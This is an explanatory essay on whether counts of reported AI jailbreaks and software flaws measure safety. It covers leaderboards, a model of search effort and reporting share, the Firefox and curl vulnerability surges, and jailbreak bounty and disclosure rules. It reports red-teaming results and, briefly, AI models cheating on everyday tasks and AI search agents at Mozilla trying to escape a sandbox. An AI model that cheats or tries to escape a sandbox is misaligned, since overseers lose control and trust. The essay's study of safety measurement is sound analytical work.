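# Do counts of reported jailbreaks and failures measure how unsafe an AI model is?

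## What a count of reported failures is, and what it is supposed to show

News stories and public leaderboards often compare AI models by how many ways people have found to make them misbehave. In July 2026, Axios reported in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that a prompt that had tricked ChatGPT into making graphic images also worked on Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared four models by running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each. Of these attacks, 63 worked across a wide range of forbidden requests on Grok 4.5, 18 did on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none did on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

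Most readers will assume that the model with the larger number is less safe. That is a fair first guess for the FAR.AI figures, because the testers treated all four models alike. But most counts accumulate over months from people who chose to look for failures and then chose to publish them, so a long list of known jailbreaks may mean that the model is weak, that it is a popular target, or both.

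### The terms and the records

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes safeguards that include training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology. A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few.

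*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts by users to get past the guardrails. So a model that gives dangerous medical advice in response to an innocent question has failed without being jailbroken.

A flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards, whether or not anyone has found it. A jailbreak is a way of exploiting a flaw, but the term "flaw" also covers weaknesses that need no attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one.

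An incident is a real-world event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, had to decide how to separate incidents from flaws because reports that fitted no category were filling their review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes their solution, which was to list incidents separately from "issues", meaning harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected. One example in the paper is research showing that small alterations to a street sign can fool an image-recognition system. This weakness becomes an incident only when a car misreads a sign on a road. A model can therefore have hundreds of known flaws and no incidents, or a single flaw that causes many incidents.

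The last distinction is between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A closed model is reachable only through its developer's service, which the developer can monitor and change. For the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' services. It ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that a host can place around a model. The firm reasoned that a motivated attacker would encounter each model in that form. A failure recorded for a closed model is therefore a failure of the whole service, while one recorded for an open-weight model may concern only the weights.

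Records of failures are scattered across many places. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems, including the bounty and disclosure channels of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, security coordinators such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and incident databases. Some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. More jailbreaks appear in research papers and in public forums and code repositories where enthusiasts catalogue them, and people post many more on social media.

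Software security has an older and more orderly system for recording flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own identifier, and McGregor and colleagues modelled their split between issues and incidents on it. Longpre and colleagues estimate that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

Someone who reads only one of these records can be badly misled. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, Davies (2025) observed that models look very easy to break in social media posts and sometimes very hard to break in companies' papers. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff attack new models to test them. Davies explained that on one model the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse but about ten minutes for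 other harmful material, so the company's document and the mocking post can both be accurate.

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

Someone who cites a count as evidence that a model is unsafe may have any of four things in mind: how many flaws the model has, how easily someone can find one, how often the model fails in ordinary use, or how much harm to expect from it. These often go together, but one model can do better than another on some of them and worse on others, and then which model is safer depends on which meaning is used.

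A count of flaws doesn't measure how hard it is to find one. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so a model with a single well-known weakness is easier to abuse than a model with fifty obscure ones. FAR.AI's test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found something close to this. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on the new model unchanged, and that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A catalogue might list that jailbreak as a single entry. Davies's team measures robustness by how long a model takes to break. A catalogue would list two models the team broke as "jailbroken", although one took about ten minutes with an attack the team already knew and the other, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

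FAR.AI also calculated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models in which it found none, it estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000, if a universal jailbreak existed. The costs and the counts rank the models alike, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same random search. A low count in one domain also doesn't imply a low count in others. Under expert-guided testing, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many as the older one. Whether the update was an improvement therefore depends on whether one is worried about pathogens or hacking.

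Models also fail in ordinary use, when no attacker is involved. The testing company Gray Swan keeps a public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that lists results for both attacks and ordinary use for each model. In November 2026, attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time per attempt on Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% on GPT-6.2 Astra. On everyday tasks with no attacker, the Gemini model cheated in 8.0% of runs and the GPT model in 0.8%. The Gemini model did worse on both measures, but its failure rate was about twice the GPT model's under attack and ten times as high in ordinary use.

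A count of jailbreaks could rank the least safe model as the safest. A model with no safeguards has no jailbreaks, strictly speaking, because it gives harmful help to anyone who asks plainly. A model that refused everything would also have none, but it would be useless. Artificial Analysis scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones so that a model that refuses everything doesn't come top. MLCommons's benchmark deals with part of this problem by reporting the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and its safety under attack. But that difference would also be small for a model that already behaves badly when nobody is attacking it.

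Expected harm depends on what a broken model can do for the person who broke it, so the easiest model to break is not necessarily the most dangerous. In October 2026 a CBS News headline, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, expressed the common view of open-weight models. Davies agrees that they are easier to break, because someone who holds the weights can remove the guardrails altogether. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes training the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had itself placed below its "High" risk level for biology. So gpt-oss was easier to misuse, but o3 could do more for an attacker who got past its safeguards. Which of them would do more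 damage in the world also depends on how many people try, how many get past o3's safeguards, and what they want. OpenAI's result is about capability, and it is also a developer's assessment of its own release.

### How flaws turn into a count

A short formula shows why a count can mislead even about the simplest of the four meanings, the number of flaws:

N = r × Σ(1 − e^(−θt))

N is the reported count, the number of distinct flaws on record for a model. The letter t stands for search effort, in hours or attempts, and θ (theta) is the find rate, the chance that an hour of searching turns up a given flaw. If θ is 0.001, the chance of missing the flaw is 0.999 in one hour and 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, in a thousand hours. The expression e^(−θt), where e is the constant 2.718..., very closely approximates the chance of missing the flaw after t hours, so the chance that somebody has found it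 by then is about 1 − e^(−θt).

The sign Σ means adding up these chances over every flaw the model has, which gives the number of flaws that searchers should have found on average. The reporting share, r, is the fraction of found flaws that reach the public record, and it is usually below one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell the company concerned. Flaws that are found but never reported are not counted in N.

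Suppose model A has 100 flaws and model B has 400, all equally hard to find. People have spent 1,000 hours looking for flaws in model A, which is famous, but only 100 hours on model B. The people who study model B also publish less.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist | 100 | 400 |
| Find rate per hour (θ) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hours of search (t) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that someone has found a given flaw | 63% | 9.5% |
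| Flaws found | 63 | 38 |
| Reporting share (r) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reported count (N) | about 32 | about 8 |
| Flaws nobody has found | 37 | 362 |

Model B has four times as many flaws as model A but only a quarter as many reports. Unequal effort is enough to reverse the order, with 63 flaws found in model A and 38 in model B, and unequal reporting then widens the gap. If model B had received the same 1,000 hours and the same reporting share as model A, its count would have been about 126, four times model A's, which matches the ratio of their flaws.

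A reader couldn't tell this from the number 8 alone. Under model A's conditions, a model with only about 25 flaws would also produce eight reports. To work out the number of flaws from a count, one has to know or estimate the effort, the find rate and the reporting share.

The same arithmetic shows that the number of flaws doesn't determine how long it takes to find one. Adding up the find rates of all a model's flaws gives the rate at which searchers find their first. That rate is 0.1 per hour for model A, so the first flaw takes ten hours to find on average, and 0.4 per hour for model B, so it takes two and a half hours. A model C with just five flaws, each with a find rate of 0.1 per hour, would have the fewest flaws of the three and could never have more than five reports, yet an attacker would need only two hours on average to break it.

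The formula simplifies a good deal by assuming that each flaw has a constant find rate and that the developer repairs nothing during the search. It also applies the same reporting share to every flaw, though people may well be more eager to publish a spectacular find than a dull one. It describes only flaws. The number of incidents depends more on how much people use the model than on how many hours they deliberately search for flaws.

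The constant find rate is the least realistic of these assumptions, because greater skill or fuller access can multiply the number of failures found in an hour of search. When Timm and colleagues replaced random search with attacks that experts had put together, they ran 500 attacks instead of 1,000, but the number of universal jailbreaks rose from 63 to 385 for Grok 4.5 and from 18 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ratio of Grok's count to Gemini's fell from 3.5 to 1.7.

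## How search effort drives the number of flaws found

Software security has better evidence than AI does on how searching harder changes the number of flaws found, because people have compared programs by their recorded vulnerabilities for decades. Some of the sharpest critics of these comparisons are the people who keep the records. Steve Christey worked on the CVE list, and Brian Martin on a separate catalogue, the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database. In *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), they complained that journalists and academics misuse such databases to judge which of two competing products is more secure.

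### From a researcher's choice to a database entry

Christey and Martin trace the steps by which a vulnerability gets into a database. A researcher picks software to examine, and has skills and tools that suit some kinds of flaw better than others. After finding a flaw, the researcher decides whether to involve the vendor and whether to publish. The database's staff then have to notice the publication, among more sources than they can follow, and decide that it is accurate and meets their criteria. A flaw is counted only if it gets through every step. In the formula above, the researcher's choices set the search effort and the find rate, and everything from the decision to publish onwards affects the reporting share.

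Selection bias is their term for distortion in what people choose to study. A researcher who looks only for a few common flaw types in programs written in one language will make those programs and flaw types look worse than the rest. Database staff add their own selection bias by following some sources and not others.

One or two researchers can change the totals. In August 2008, a single researcher used simple but effective methods to look for flaws in how programs handle symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and caused a significant spike in a ten-year record of such flaws. From 2012, two researchers did the same to a single product, which put both among the top reporters of vulnerabilities for the period. Counts can also fall when one person stops publishing. One prominent researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping new ones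 private to give a new business an advantage.

Christey (2006) had already described a larger case in *Open Letter on the Interpretation of "Vulnerability Statistics"*. People thought that only Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a problem with browser vulnerabilities until researchers started examining other browsers. Christey considered this kind of bias unmeasurable because nobody knows how many flaws exist in total.

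### Firefox in 2026

Figures from the browser Firefox in 2026 show how much searching can change a count, which the earlier examples do not quantify. This was effectively a natural experiment, because the searching changed abruptly while the program stayed much the same.

In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser. Early in 2026, staff at Anthropic used the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox's source code. Anthropic said they chose Firefox because the browser is complex and among the best-tested open-source projects. The model reported its first serious flaw after twenty minutes. By the time the staff had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*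 lists 22 of the findings as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity.

Mozilla's engineers then built their own system for running such searches, and later gave it a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Firefox's technology chief Bobby Holley announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that the new release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities this model had identified. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, 14 to 21 times its usual monthly number in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the breakdown below, but divides 111 of the bugs only roughly into thirds.

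| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's system with other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques inside Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Fuzzing, an older technique, means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. The fuzzing row serves as a rough control, because if Firefox's code had suddenly become fifteen or twenty times worse, the older techniques should also have found far more bugs than the roughly 37 they did. Adding all 41 outside reports, some of which probably also came from people using AI, brings the figure to 78, about three times the total for a normal month.

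The age of some of the bugs also suggests that search effort drives the number found. Mozilla published a sample of twelve reports, including one on a bug that had been in the browser for 15 years and another on a bug that had been there for 20. Mozilla says it picked the sample somewhat arbitrarily, so we can't infer from it what share of the 423 bugs were old.

Part of the April peak is due to timing, because the figures record when Mozilla fixed a bug, not when someone found it. But February and March were also high, with 60 to 70 fixes each. Mozilla fixed about 550 bugs over the three months, compared with 60 to 90 over three ordinary months of 2025.

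The case doesn't separate the effects of longer searching and better searching. Between the scan that found 22 vulnerabilities and the one that found 271, the model improved, Mozilla built its own search system, and the search covered more of the browser. Both t and θ went up, but nobody has published the search hours that would show by how much.

Someone who saw only the reports from outside Mozilla would have counted 41 bugs in April, less than a tenth of the total. Anyone who counts the known jailbreaks of a closed AI model is in roughly the same position, because Longpre and colleagues found that developers publish little.

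### Whether the number reveals poor code

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), called 271 "an extraordinary number", and many people will conclude from it that Firefox's programmers write bad code. That conclusion has some basis, because the browser had been less secure than its record suggested. The flaws were real, Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, and Holley conceded that even one such bug would have been cause for alarm in 2025.

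To tell whether it was less secure than other software, one would have to search other programs equally hard. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) offers a partial test. It reported that the same model found one vulnerability in curl, the data-transfer program that Stenberg maintains and that more than 30 billion devices use. Judging by the counts alone, 271 to 1, curl looks far better built.

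Some of that gap must come from size, since a browser is a much bigger program. Some also comes from earlier searching, because many others had already examined the code that Mythos searched. A month before the Mythos result, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Approaching zero bugs?* that the project was receiving security reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate of earlier years, and that 15 to 16% of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

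Even so, many flaws remained in curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) describes a community search that followed the Mythos result and led to 18 fixes in one release, a record for curl at the time. One of the flaws dated from 2001. In the same period, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. By the time of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026, the project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. Stenberg later announced another 22 vulnerabilities for version 8.23.0. Mythos's single find was therefore a poor measure of curl in May, since it left out dozens of flaws.

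Some real difference between the two programs probably remains. The 18 flaws in curl's record release were all of low or medium severity, and only one of the 22 that followed was rated high. But the counts of 271 and 1 don't measure that difference, because the searches began under such different conditions.

Software can also have many flaws and still be well defended. Anthropic's staff gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws they had submitted and asked it to build working attacks. After several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, it had succeeded with two, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that confines a compromised web page. The result reflects the model's limits as well as the browser's defences, and stronger models may do better. Mozilla's logs also record many attempts by the AI models in its search system to escape the sandbox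 by a route that engineers had already closed by changing the browser's design.

Mozilla also repaired the flaws it found, so by the end of April Firefox had hundreds fewer flaws than in January, even though its list of known flaws was far longer.

### The growth of the CVE list

The number of recorded flaws is also rising for software as a whole. The CVE list gained about 48,000 entries in 2025. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) projected 65,632 for 2026, based on entries published through April.

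How surprising this is depends on the forecast used for comparison. Gamblin used a figure of 43,757 from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, and found the list running 46% ahead of it. But Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that the forecast FIRST published in February had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from about 30,000 to 118,000. Gamblin's projection is only about 10% above that median and well inside the interval.

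The causes are in dispute too. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of the rise to AI tools that search for flaws on their own. Gamblin's breakdown supports a more administrative explanation. GitHub, the code-hosting company, added 4,313 entries in the first four months of 2026, against 785 in the same months of 2025, as its staff gave CVE numbers to existing advisories that had lacked them. VulnCheck, a company that assigns numbers to flaws nobody else has claimed, went from 26 entries to 837. Gamblin estimated that AI had discovered less than 1% of the total.

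That estimate probably understates AI's part in finding flaws. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it found internally in Firefox 150 under three CVE entries, so the largest known set of AI discoveries adds very little to the list. Gamblin's account of where the new entries came from is still convincing for the early months of the year, because the GitHub records alone make up more than half of the growth over 2025.

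Gamblin and Eireann Leverett, a colleague at FIRST, later published a fuller update. According to the summary in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), they point to both AI discovery and cataloguing, and add that there is more software than before and that many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time.

These causes act on different parts of the formula. Giving numbers to old advisories raises the reporting share. AI tools raise search effort and the find rate, while attention to a neglected project raises its search effort from almost nothing. Only the growth in software adds flaws, and it can do so without any single program getting worse. If software had become much more dangerous, we would also expect more flaws that attackers use or seem likely to use, but Gamblin and Leverett found that the number of these had stayed largely flat.

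### The honeymoon effect

Search effort also varies over the life of a single product. The usual models of software reliability assume that people find bugs fastest just after release, when the easy ones are still there to find. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues tested this assumption on 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. If the first vulnerability took longer, they said the release had a honeymoon.

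In 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%, the wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. The median wait for the first was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If people searched at a steady rate from the day of release, the first wait would be longer slightly less than half the time, because there would be one fewer flaw left to find during the second. So the honeymoon effect is real but moderate, and nearly four in ten releases did not show it. Its exact size is also uncertain, because the paper gives separate median ratios of 1.23 for open-source and 1.48 for closed-source software, which are hard to reconcile with 1.54 for the whole set.

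The most likely explanation is that attackers need time to learn a program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a new release was also present in earlier versions, so people had been missing it, sometimes for years. When the first flaw was in newly written code, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high. Clark and colleagues suggest that one discovery speeds up the next because the second flaw may resemble the first or be found with the same tools, and because news of a weakness attracts other attackers.

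One of their examples shows how the effect can reverse a comparison. Microsoft credited its new development process with a 45% improvement, because people had found 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista in its first year and 119 in Windows XP. But XP had been on sale for about six years by then, and people had found only 28 in its first year. Vista had more than twice as many known vulnerabilities as XP had at the same age. That comparison isn't fair either, since far more people may have been looking for flaws in Windows by the time Vista came out.

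Likewise, a newly launched AI model may have no reported jailbreaks because nobody has learned to attack it yet. It is much less clear how long a model's honeymoon lasts. Clark and colleagues' data end in 2008, when searching was slower, whereas many people start trying to break a prominent model within hours of its release.

Old attacks can also shorten a honeymoon. Clark and colleagues found that in about a fifth of their cases, the first flaw in a new release was already public from an older version. Counting these flaws reduced the median wait for a first flaw from 110 days to 83. FAR.AI's testers likewise found that a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. A model that closely resembles its predecessor should therefore have a shorter honeymoon than one with redesigned safeguards, even if the new safeguards are no stronger.

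A month-old model's count is therefore not comparable with the total for a model that has been available for two years. Comparing counts from each model's first three months is fairer, though Vista and XP show that equal age doesn't guarantee equal search effort.

### When a high count is bad news

Meneely and Keller (2025), in *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, ask the reader to choose between two planes after talking briefly with each plane's mechanic. One mechanic wears a suit, describes a 1,000-point checklist and has found no problems. The other has grease under her fingernails and a clipboard listing every repair she has made in ten years, with notes on how each fault arose and what the team did to prevent it from happening again. Most people would choose her plane, even though it has the longer list of faults.

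The story works because the second mechanic's notes are so good. A plane that keeps breaking down could also have ten years of repairs, and a passenger who saw only the number of repairs could not tell the two planes apart. Meneely and Keller accept that a fix proves there was a mistake. They compare it to catching a mouse, which shows that the house had mice but also that the trap works. They object to treating the number of fixes as the number of flaws. They also warn that engineers who suffer for admitting mistakes will stop admitting them.

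They propose using the number of reported vulnerabilities as a denominator. One of their metrics, type recidivism, is the share of a project's reported vulnerabilities that repeat a type already reported there. If 30 of 40 reports repeat an earlier type, the figure is 75%, which suggests that the developers are patching individual cases without fixing the cause. A project with no reports has no score, so developers can't get a perfect score by not looking for vulnerabilities.

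This is a better question to ask of a developer, but the answer still depends on search effort. If a project's flaws fall into ten types, the first five reports might include no repeats, but a hundred reports must include at least 90. A researcher who hunts for one kind of flaw, like the one behind the 2008 spike, would also raise the figure. The metric is safer for following one project over time than for ranking several.

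The defence of high counts also assumes that the flaws have been fixed. An entry in a vulnerability database usually comes with a fix, but a published jailbreak may keep working for months. A long list of jailbreaks that still work is a bad sign no matter how much searching produced it, as is a list that keeps growing with variants of the same trick.

A high count that took little effort is the worst sign. In the example of models A and B above, searchers found 63 flaws in model A in 1,000 hours and 38 in model B in 100 hours, or 0.063 an hour for A and 0.38 for B. Model B has more flaws, so the hourly rates rank the two models correctly, unlike the raw counts. But the rates differ by six to one, while the true ratio of flaws is four to one. The rates overstate the gap because searchers had already found most of A's flaws by the end of the 1,000 hours and were finding new ones more slowly.

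## Why some found flaws are reported and others are not

Someone who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer, publish it, sell it or keep it secret. Publishing puts it on the public record immediately. If the finder tells only the developer, the jailbreak may become public later or never. If the finder sells it or keeps it secret, it usually stays hidden until someone else finds it. The reporting share, r, is the combined result of these choices.

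The share of found flaws that gets reported varies between developers, because finders face different rewards, contracts and legal risks at each, and at some they have nobody to tell. This variation can distort comparisons between models. A low share wouldn't change the models' order if it were equal for all of them, since publishing a tenth of the flaws found in each would shrink every count tenfold.

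### Where a finder can take a jailbreak

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. AI developers that run them mostly exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the field in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI limit their programmes to conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or break-ins to other users' accounts.

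Even OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their reward programmes for jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks, pointing researchers instead to occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its campaign on biological weapons into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for similar finds, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both companies choose among applicants and require a nondisclosure agreement (NDA).

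| Developer and kind of jailbreak | Route for a report | Reward | Terms on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weapons | Private bounty | Up to $50,000 | NDA covers all findings |
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | Private bounty | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, hacking with Claude Fable 5 | Open programme | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
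| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Email address | None stated | None specific to jailbreaks |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | None | None stated |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated | None stated |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None | None stated |

The rules Anthropic published for its security bounty in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks from rewards but give an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem in Anthropic's case when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to take a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction.

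Companies that provide an address for reporting flaws don't always answer the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included screenshots of harmful responses, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report published on 5 December 2026, covers a similar complaint from a researcher who alleges that Anthropic ignores such emails and that a jailbreak still works.

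Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits partly explains why developers don't respond to reports. Acknowledging a report creates a record that a victim's lawyers could later use to argue negligence. The motive is plausible, but a developer with too few staff to answer reports would also fail to respond.

Google has given a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. It says such a programme is unsuited to them because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback buttons but got no acknowledgement. The form let them complain about a particular response but had no place to describe a jailbreak method.

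Many people who find flaws never choose a reporting route. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and fewer still knew about security coordinators such as CERT. Only three of the twelve systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to finders who fear legal trouble, because trying to get harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Companies often promise not to sue good-faith researchers, but they attach this promise to security programmes, and it may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) called on developers to give independent researchers better protection, in support of a 34-author paper.

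People who find that an image generator produces sexual images of children may very rarely report it, because keeping the evidence or sending it to the developer could be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do in this situation. A public count could therefore miss some of the worst failures of image models while including many harmless ones.

If a developer has no channel for reporting flaws, the public count falls when finders give up and rises when they post the jailbreak on social media, as many do. So a developer with no channel could have a longer public list of flaws than one with a confidential bounty, even if people had found the same flaws in both models.

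### Confidential bounties

Some bounty programs broadly restrict what participants can disclose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* states that the NDA applies to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic forbids participants in its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A working jailbreak for biological weapons and the answers it produces are both dangerous in the wrong hands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but they want finders to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want finders to be free to tell governments and other affected developers.

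Developers also have a reason to keep jailbreaks secret that applies to fewer software bugs. A technique that one company has blocked may still work on other companies' models, so publishing it after the first fix could help people attack those models. But the other companies also need to be warned quickly for the same reason, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the bounty agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may warn them. Anthropic's open jailbreak programme explicitly allows finders to warn other companies. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* under which its staff warn developers in advance about universal jailbreaks they find but remain free to publish them.

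A confidential bounty can raise the number of flaws found while lowering the number made public. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, each found at a rate of 0.001 per hour of search. Without a bounty, people search for 500 hours, find 39 flaws and publish half of them, so the reported count is about 20. Now suppose the developer offers a large reward to finders who sign an NDA. The money attracts another 1,000 hours of search, which doubles the number found to 78. But most finders want the reward, so only a tenth of the flaws found become public, and the reported count is about 8. With these figures, the bounty lowers the count whenever fewer than about a quarter of the flaws found become public.

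The lower public count doesn't show whether the model is safer, because it is 8 whether the developer fixes all of the other 70 flaws or none of them. If its engineers fix them all, the model becomes much safer, but if they fix none, it is as weak as before and more people know how to break it.

Some bounties also target flaws before release. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters it had not yet deployed. If the company fixes a flaw at that stage, the flaw never enters the record of a released model. If a competitor skips this testing, someone may find the same flaw in its model after launch and report it publicly.

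Confidentiality requirements may also discourage people from looking for flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty, including one from a user who was interested in the work but reluctant to sign the NDA. A few comments aren't enough to estimate how many skilled people stay away.

Developers also grade the severity of submissions themselves, often by private criteria, though Anthropic has published a draft severity framework for hacking-related jailbreaks as a starting point for discussion. Developers have a reason to grade low because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers. Low grades reduce the count directly if it includes only accepted reports, and indirectly if disappointed finders stop submitting.

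Confidentiality terms can change how many flaws are publicly reported, even when the number of flaws stays the same. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a model for finding flaws in software, and at first required them to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the company had begun to let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public.

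### Money and fame

Rewards encourage people to look for flaws. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports on a contest that offered money for getting past Anthropic's safeguards on eight successive levels. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, or nearly 900 each on average. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a single universal jailbreak, and another used one that the organisers judged borderline universal. HackerOne, which ran the bounty platform, published the results, so the contest added to the public record as well as to the number of jailbreaks found.

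Many bounties pay only the first finder. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's security bounty rewards only the first report of each flaw. Someone who suspects that others have already found a flaw has little reason to report it. The missing repeat reports don't change the number of distinct flaws recorded, but they would have helped show how easy each flaw is to find.

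A small number of payouts is hard to interpret. The Effective Altruism Forum post found that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded six reports, and that the average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but it was also possible that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI accepted as few reports as possible to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The six reports also provide no evidence about jailbreaks, because the programme excludes them.

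Rewards also steer people towards particular kinds of flaw. Pogorelec (2026) reported a new maximum reward for exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty (*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum is more than three times what the company pays for a universal jailbreak in biology. A researcher who has the skills to find either and wants more money might well look for a software flaw rather than a jailbreak.

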